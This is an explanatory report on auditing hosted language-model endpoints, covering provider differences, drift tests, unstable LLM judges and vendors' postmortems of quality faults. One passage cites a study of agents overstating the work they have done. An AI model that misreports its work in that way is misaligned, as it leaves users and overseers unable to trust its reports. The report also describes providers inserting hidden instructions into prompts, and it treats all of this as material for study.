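Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied providers of open-weight models in late 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* Providers often listed similar prices for the same model, but their context limits, supported features and error messages varied more. An endpoint with a short context limit may be unable to continue a long agent session. If an endpoint returns the wrong error code, the scaffold may retry a request that cannot succeed or give up on one that would have worked on a retry. The study did not test whether the providers' answers were equally good. The researchers work for a company that runs a routing service, which has a commercial interest in such differences.

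Default settings can matter as much as the weights. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) called 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash with their default reasoning settings. Eleven reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did so on 38%. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), wrong settings for how the model picks its words caused a significant share of the strange benchmark scores that users reported for the company's models. The shop can avoid some of these problems by choosing its settings explicitly.

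Hidden instructions are harder to control. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for them by comparing each provider's reported input token count with the count the official template should produce. According to Parikh's summary, 44% of 75 endpoints did not match the template, and some had added instructions. Parikh also found a Kimi K2.5 endpoint that added 19 tokens to each request. Almost all of these tokens disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt (the instructions that normally open a conversation), so an agent with its own instructions might not be affected. Two other endpoints kept their extra text even with a system prompt.

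### Testing whether two endpoints match

Customers cannot inspect the weights behind an endpoint, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to the trusted copy. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is based on the number of positions where they have the same character. The distance between the endpoint and the copy is then

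average similarity within the endpoint's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sources have the same distribution, the expected distance is zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

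In trials with known alterations, such as quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt, so a pass does not prove that two endpoints are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, gives the same warning.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers in summer 2024. The endpoints served four of Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's four endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

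A model can fail a test without solving fewer tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

The failures may also have harmless causes. *DiFR* (2025) used another method and found substantial differences between providers of Llama 3.1 8B, but notes that they could come from degraded service or from a different but acceptable template. Parikh reports that when the AgentProv researchers added a hidden prompt, Model Equality Testing rejected models with the right weights 67% of the time. Such a rejection may still be a useful warning for a shop, since a hidden prompt can also change how its agent behaves.

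### A newer audit

The 2024 results describe old models and services that may have changed since. In October 2026, Parikh audited 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter. The method sends 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", and compares the answers with profiles of 94 models. In a separate check, 40 such answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time.

The answers matched the claimed model at 92 of the 96 endpoints. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 differed significantly. Eighteen of these still matched the claimed model, so most of the detectable differences probably came from how providers ran the model. The 2024 audit used different tests and reference points, so the fall in the share that differed, from 35% to 23%, is not evidence of improvement.

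One of the four mismatches was an endpoint for Llama 4 Maverick that appeared to serve Google's Gemma 4. It usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The provider said it was serving Meta's official eight-bit version but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Another looked like Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off, and the other two remain unexplained.

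On the day of the audit, OpenRouter's default routing sent four of ten Maverick requests to an endpoint whose token counts matched Gemma's. With that routing, two different models could have chosen an agent's steps within the same task. A tester can prevent this by naming one provider and turning off automatic substitution.

### Tool calls from Kimi providers

One-word answers are weak evidence of how well an agent uses tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool use more directly. In November 2025 Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each provider and checked whether the tool calls matched the tools' schemas. The table shows the percentage of invalid calls for two versions of Kimi K2. SGLang is an inference engine like vLLM.

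| Provider or engine | K2 Thinking | K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 0% | 0% |
| Fireworks | 0% | 0% |
| SiliconFlow | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| NovitaAI | 3.5% | 0% |
| AtlasCloud | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| SGLang | 4.5% | 26.9% |
| vLLM | 12.8% | 24.0% |
| DeepInfra | 13.1% | 0% |
| Together | 15.4% | 28.0% |
| Chutes | 17.0% | 3.3% |

A provider's result with K2 0905 was a poor guide to its result with K2 Thinking. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with K2 0905, but 13.1% of its calls with K2 Thinking were invalid. AtlasCloud did much worse with K2 0905 than with K2 Thinking. The shop would therefore need to test the endpoint it plans to use.

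Moonshot also measured whether each provider's model called tools on the same requests as the official service, using a score on which 100% is perfect agreement. It ran its own service repeatedly to allow for random variation. For K2 Thinking, those runs averaged 76% and never fell below 75.8%, so Moonshot accepted any provider above 73%. Chutes scored 68.1% and called tools on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service. With K2 0905, a schema check found no invalid calls from Groq, but Groq's agreement score was only 69.5%, compared with an average of 84% for repeated official runs.

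Moonshot sells its own service, so it benefits when other providers do badly. It also uses its own service's decisions about when to call a tool as the standard for other providers, although a different decision is not always wrong. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside test by Andon Labs that favoured the official service but gives no figures.

In April 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader verifier with six checks, including ones for image input, long mathematical answers and software repair. The company said differences between other providers and its own service were widespread and promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement gives scores only for its own service. The November 2025 figures show how large the gaps can be, but they are too old to guide a choice of provider now.

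### How errors build up over a task

Moonshot's tool-call test checks single responses, but an agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task. If moving to another endpoint adds a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of avoiding such an error for 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that completed 80% of its 50-step tasks on the original endpoint would then complete about 48%.

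Retries can greatly reduce the loss. If the scaffold recovers from a share r of these errors, the success rate is multiplied by (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))⁵⁰.

| Share of errors recovered | Multiplier | Success rate, if originally 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 62% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 76% |
| 99% | 0.995 | 80% |

An invalid-call rate cannot be converted directly into a task success rate, because the result depends on whether the agent can recover from invalid calls. If every invalid call ended the task, DeepInfra's 13.1% rate for K2 Thinking would, by the same arithmetic, leave less than a 0.1% chance of completing 50 calls. If the scaffold could retry each invalid call up to twice, and every attempt independently carried the same risk, the chance would be about 89%.

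Real retries are often less effective than this because the cause of the error, such as a faulty template, may still be there on the second attempt. In the single-call experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, a plain retry helped much less than sending the model the specific errors. Retries also work only when the failure is visible, and they can cause harm. For example, if a refund goes through but the confirmation times out, the agent may pay the customer again.

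The most direct evidence would come from running complete tasks through different providers with the same scaffold. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether agents overstate the work they have done, partly does this. It ran DeepSeek through Baidu and Novita, and Qwen through Alibaba and Novita, with ten runs of each of five scenarios at each provider. Its main results combine the providers, so they don't describe any provider alone. Fifty runs per provider would also reveal only large differences. If both success rates were near 50%, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 20 percentage points.

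The shop would need roughly 1,000 independent runs at each endpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 80% to 75%. Gao and colleagues' test needs only 200 to 250 short answers from the endpoint, but it can't show whether a difference affects the shop's customers. The shop should alternate its runs between the two endpoints over several days, so that a temporary problem at one isn't mistaken for a lasting difference.

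## Repeated tests of hosted models over time

The provider audits compared endpoints at about the same time. To find out whether one endpoint changes, researchers have to test it again later. Drift is any change over time in the measured behaviour of a system that keeps the same name, whatever the cause. A repeated test is evidence of drift only if the results differ by more than the ordinary variation between runs, and researchers did not check this in several well-known tests.

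### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the most famous study of drift, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight sets of tasks. In one set, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

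The June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). Only half were composite, so it scored about 50%. It had also stopped showing its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

The paper's first version tested only 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model could pass such a test by always answering yes, without recognizing primes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability, because neither version could really do the task.

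The revised paper added 500 composites, and a large gap remained. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, which are hard to tell from primes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could identify many of the easy ones, such as 16,450, which ends in zero.

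The answer format caused similar confusion in a programming test. The share of GPT-4's solutions that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share that worked rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. The test had only 50 problems, so that rise could be due to chance, but the fall to 10% is too large to be. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change like this can hurt a business as much as a loss of ability, since software that reads the model's output may stop working.

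The same update could also improve a system's performance. One of the eight tests used a scaffold from the LangChain software library to run a simple agent that searched Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the agent answered 1.2% of questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June. In one March example, the model found the right answer but wrote it in a format the scaffold could not read. Chen and colleagues suggest that such errors explain part of the difference.

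An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. To check how much of such change was random, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while the March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%.

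OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate, dated snapshots, so they were openly different models. The study is good evidence of what can happen when an alias moves to a new version or a company upgrades, but it is not evidence that a fixed snapshot changes.

### Successive releases of open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Moving Target*, using models with downloadable weights. They ran three successive releases from each of four model families in the same software, so changes in a provider's service could not affect the results. They gave each model 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three wordings of each prompt. The benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals.

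Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next. Chance would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points if every release in a family had been equally good. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons.

| Model family | Average change, in points | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
| Yi | 8.6 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | 8.3 | 34.7 | 9.6 |
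| Mistral | 3.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Mistral's scores changed only slightly more than chance would predict. Model size does not explain the difference from Qwen, since both families stayed at about seven billion parameters.

Some of the drops may have the same cause as GPT-4's apparent decline. Fan and colleagues limited every reply to 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning, and for those prompts they took the last answer letter in the text as the model's answer. A newer model that reasons at greater length could therefore lose points because the limit cut it off before it answered. Qwen's largest drop, from 51.3% to 24.7% on truthfulness, left it near random guessing among four options, which looks more like a format problem than a loss of knowledge.

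The researchers tested only small models and used modified versions of four of the five benchmarks. They say their results do not extend to closed or larger models. Within those limits, the study supports retesting with each new release, whether scores change because of ability or format.

### Tracking token probabilities

Customers can find out when an alias moves or a developer publishes a new release, but a provider can also change what it serves under a fixed name without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities to check for such unannounced changes, without running the model on any useful task.

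A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test has five steps.

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat the request to get several readings for each token. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher.
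3. Average each token's readings, separately for the earlier and later periods.
4. Find the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences across all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Check whether S could be due to chance with a permutation test, the same random splitting that Model Equality Testing uses.

For example, suppose there are only two tokens. One token's average goes from −1.2 to −1.5, and the other's goes from −2.0 to −1.9. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2.

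A single letter is enough because most changes to a model, such as further training or quantization, affect nearly all its weights and therefore its response to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, and it could detect changes as small as one step of further training. When they compared an altered model and an unaltered one with the original, the altered one had the larger S about 92% of the time. The equivalent figure for Model Equality Testing was 67%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

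The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Total tracking time, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
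| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of tracking, or 0.27 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 a year. One of Azure's changes affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI's own endpoints showed none.

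If changes came independently at the average rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of at least one change between March and September. This is a rough guide for the shop, because rates varied greatly between providers and one provider may update many endpoints at once. Finding no changes at OpenAI is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year, even if changes are independent.

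The live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Chauvin and colleagues had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Smaller changes would not have raised an alarm, nor would a gradual change spread over weeks.

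An alarm also does not identify its cause, which could be a new version of the model or any of the serving differences found between providers. At one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

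Checking the log probabilities of a hosted model's first token can reveal that the model has changed, but it doesn't measure any effect on tasks. In the laboratory, the method can detect a single step of further training, which would rarely make a noticeable difference to the customers of a shop that uses the model. It could also miss a provider shortening long replies, since this need not affect the first token. The method works only where an endpoint returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. It is best used as a cheap way to decide when to repeat more expensive tests.

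### Daily benchmarks

Running a benchmark every day measures performance directly, but it costs far more. DailyBench, which Chauvin and colleagues describe, tested five models four times a day on a general set of language tasks. Its creator stopped running it after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attempt, with about 105 short tests such as naming a bird from a photo, decoding a word and solving a logic puzzle. (The paper gives the total as both 105 and 102, and its list of tests adds up to 107.) The models cannot use tools, so these are not agent tests. The paper covers 16 models over two weeks in August 2026. Eleven were tested daily, and the more expensive ones were tested less often.

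Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance "varies meaningfully day to day", enough to change the rankings. They give no error bars, but the number of tests is enough to estimate how much daily scores could vary by chance. For a model with 70% accuracy on 105 tests, the standard error of one day's score is at most

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 105) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

An unchanged model could therefore score 66% one day and 74% the next. With 11 models each tested on 15 days, about eight of the 165 scores should fall more than two standard errors from the model's true average.

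The standard error is usually smaller than 4.5 points because the same tests recur every day. If a model always passes 70% of the tests and always fails the rest, its score will not vary. The actual chance variation lies somewhere between zero and 4.5 points. Testers could measure it by running the benchmark several times on the same day, then check whether scores vary more between days than within them. They would need the same comparison to estimate the model × date variance missing from the leaderboard analysis. GardenBench runs only once a day, so its data cannot separate chance variation from real differences between days.

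The reported patterns look much like chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, so they would often swap places even if daily noise were only two points. The largest swings were in two DeepSeek models that cannot process images and took only the 35 text tests, which raises the maximum standard error to about six points. Command R+ took the same 35 tests and had smaller swings, but it failed every cipher and logic puzzle, which left its score less room to vary.

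One drop in an earlier trial might reflect a real change in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a record score of almost 75% on July 26 and fell the next day, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had modified the model after release. The researchers suggest that the two are connected. However, a score is likely to fall after a record high, and Command A+ also dropped sharply on July 27 with no reported change to that model.

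GardenBench could still detect a lasting change if its creators averaged the daily scores over longer periods. The difference between two 15-day averages for the same model would have a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, so a lasting drop of more than about three points should be visible. But the benchmark runs at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so it could miss problems that occur only at busy times.

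### Daily tests of coding agents

A few projects repeat tests on complete agents and publish error bars. The independent group MarginLab tests Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 tasks a day from the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives how large a change in the pass rate must be for MarginLab to treat it as statistically significant.

| Attempts | Change needed, in points |
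|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 |

A daily result can therefore reveal only a severe fault, while a monthly average can reveal a small but lasting decline. Neither reliably detects a short, moderate fault. If a bug lowered the pass rate by ten points for two days, the daily change would be below the threshold, and the four-week average would fall by only 0.7 points.

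Around the start of 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about four points over a month, according to a post on frontpage, a copy of the discussion site Hacker News. In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

Even a significant drop in the score may come from a change to the scaffold rather than the model. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code, so the scaffold can change between tests. These tests suit a customer who installs every update and wants to know how the whole product performs, but a company that keeps an old version of the scaffold would need a separate test.

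A long series of tests will also produce some false alarms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily SWE-Bench Pro results for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 90% confidence intervals. Even if an agent never changed, about nine or ten of its 95 intervals would be expected to miss its true pass rate. Like a stock chart, the plot shows each day's change as a bar from the previous day's score, with a line for that day's confidence interval. This can mislead readers, because the difference between two days' scores is about 1.4 times as uncertain as a single day's score.

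A test can miss a decline if it has too few runs. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* page reports no declines on any of seven coding tasks, but it has only three to six runs of each task for the latest week, so a drop would have to be very large to stand out.

The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that, of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, an automated process flagged 200 as broken and human engineers identified 249. A broken task that an agent always fails cannot reveal a decline, so it wastes part of the sample, though it does not create false drift. The share of broken tasks in MarginLab's selected set may be different.

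### Graders that vary

Software repair tests can check an answer by running code, but many other tests use a language model as a judge. The judge is often a hosted model too, so its verdicts on the same answers can vary.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four judges on saved answers from ten models. The judges ran through Google's cloud service at temperature zero, and each repeated every judgement ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge compares two answers to the same prompt, the flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts.

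| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% |

These rates may be too low, because the service could have reused some stored replies instead of judging the answers again.

Random flips matter less when a test averages many verdicts. With Gemini as the judge, the sets of top one, three and five models stayed the same in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, the top-three or top-five sets differed between the runs in about half of all pairs.

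The effect of switching judges does not average out in the same way. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reversed the order of about five of the 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard. Gemini and the Sonnet judges disagreed on 18% to 29% of pairs, although Ayyagari notes that a length limit cut off some answers, which may have affected these figures. On MT-Bench, which scores from 1 to 10, the choice of judge changed the average by about two points. A tester who used a newer judge in September could easily mistake that difference for drift in the agent.

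Researchers cannot always keep using the same judge. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google's service withdrew the older one during the study. The names used to call the four judges could also have been aliases, although the version the service reported for each judge stayed the same throughout the main experiment.

The shop wouldn't need a judge if it checked its database, as τ-bench does, but a language model would still play the customer. If that model changes, the simulated customer may give clearer or vaguer instructions, which could change the agent's score even though the agent is the same. The shop could detect a change in a judge by grading the March conversations again in September, but to detect a change in the simulated customer, it would need to run new conversations with an agent it knows has not changed.

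## Providers' own accounts of lost quality

Outside tests can show that an agent has become worse, but the cause often lies in servers or product code that only the provider can inspect. Providers sometimes publish a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong and how they fixed it. Anthropic's postmortems of September 2025 and April 2026 together trace six changes from release to reversal. OpenAI's posts of July 29, 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol describe improvements, but the GardenBench researchers connected an announcement that day with a fall in the model's score.

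### Server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in late August.

| Fault | Began | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix released September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Change undone September 2 |
| Error in choosing tokens | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Change undone September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

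The routing fault sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

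Some had far more than one misrouted request because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one request was likely to get the follow-ups too. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests per session and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. With independent routing, about a third of sessions would contain at least one misrouted request, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of sessions would contain any, but all 50 requests in those sessions would go to the wrong server.

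The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A test through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the problem, even on the same model snapshot.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

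The token-choice error had a longer history.

1. To write each token, the software finds the most probable candidates and picks among them at random. Anthropic's models run across many chips, which have to agree on the ranking.
2. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could disagree, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
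3. On August 26, 2025 Anthropic released new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. Without it, that method sometimes picked entirely the wrong tokens, depending on the batch size and on how the model was set up.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. It also varied with batch size, which depends on what other customers are doing, so an outside tester would have had little chance of reproducing it. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

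Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, the company had identified the causes by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17. Anthropic reported no ongoing problems in its September 12 notice, but the routing fix did not reach all of its own platforms until September 16 and was still rolling out to Bedrock when Anthropic published its postmortem.

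Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. It gives several reasons why these missed the faults that lowered Claude's quality. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a task. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

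The routing fault could easily go unnoticed in an average success rate. If misrouting made a task 20 percentage points less likely to succeed (an invented figure), the average would fall by 0.16 points when 0.8% of tasks were misrouted and by 3.2 points at the 16% peak. Even the larger fall would be too small for a week of MarginLab's daily coding tests to detect.

The 20 points are hypothetical because Anthropic published only the share of requests that were misrouted, not how much worse the answers were. The shop could not work out from the postmortem how many refunds an agent would have got wrong.

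### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 23, 2026, deals with changes to the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, lower token use | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour's inactivity | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
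| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter replies | A 3% drop on one coding-quality evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately. A model generally does better when it reasons for longer, but Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and long reasoning used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product, but it misjudged what users wanted. Although it added start-up notices and a visible effort selector, most people stayed on medium, so a score measured at high effort no longer described what they were using. Since the reversal, Opus 4.7 has defaulted to an even higher level, xhigh, and other models to high.

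The caching change was meant to save money. Claude Code keeps a processed copy of the conversation so that the next request costs less, but the copy expires after a period of inactivity. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone with 900,000 tokens of context returns after an hour. The service must then reprocess everything, which uses up a large part of that customer's allowance. Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed.

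Because of a bug, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn. Claude still had a record of its actions but, increasingly, not of the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current step. The repeated deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the stored copy, so the change, which was meant to cut costs, probably raised them. Anthropic believes this mismatch is why some customers' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

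The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's everyday use of Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its code review tool on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

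Because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting Claude's text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

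The 3% drop is the only measurement of lost quality in either postmortem. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or make clear whether 3% means percentage points. Reporting only the evaluation that changed can exaggerate an effect, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. An outside test such as MarginLab's would probably have missed the drop, because four days of its runs come to 200 attempts, enough to detect only a change of roughly seven points or more.

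### The product and the programming interface

The 2025 faults affected customers of the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model instead of going through the provider's own product. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not the API. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, likewise says that the complaints had real causes, which lay in the scaffold and not in the models.

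A benchmark that ran its own scaffold through the API would therefore have shown steady results throughout March and April. Those results would have been accurate for the model but misleading about Claude Code. The shop would have avoided all three changes if it ran its own scaffold on the API, but could have inherited them if it built its agent on Anthropic's kit.

Even tests of the product itself can miss a loss of quality. A benchmark that starts every task in a new session and runs it without a break would not reveal the caching bug. A test that sets the effort level explicitly would miss a change in the default.

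A product can also perform better than an API test suggests. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played a public set of puzzle games whose rules it had to discover. It scored 13.3% with the benchmark's official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarizes a long history so that the work can continue. The score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

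ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so the official result understated what the model could do in those products. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out each game again at every move, which suggests why the Claude Code bug was so disruptive. But OpenAI changed both settings at once in its headline comparison, so the 25-point gain does not measure the effect of retained reasoning alone. Puzzle games may also depend on retained reasoning more than software repair does.

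OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish the higher figure, which The Decoder compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told the outlet that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons uneven, but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues linked Sol's drop in GardenBench's trial run to an announcement posted on X. They reproduce the post in an appendix and describe the changes as "enhancements" meant to refine performance.

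| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | GardenBench's trial begins |
| July 26 | Sol reaches its record, almost 75% |
| July 27 | Sol falls behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 again |
| July 28 | The trial ends |
| July 29 | OpenAI announces the alterations |
| August 17–31 | Sol averages 73% in the main study |

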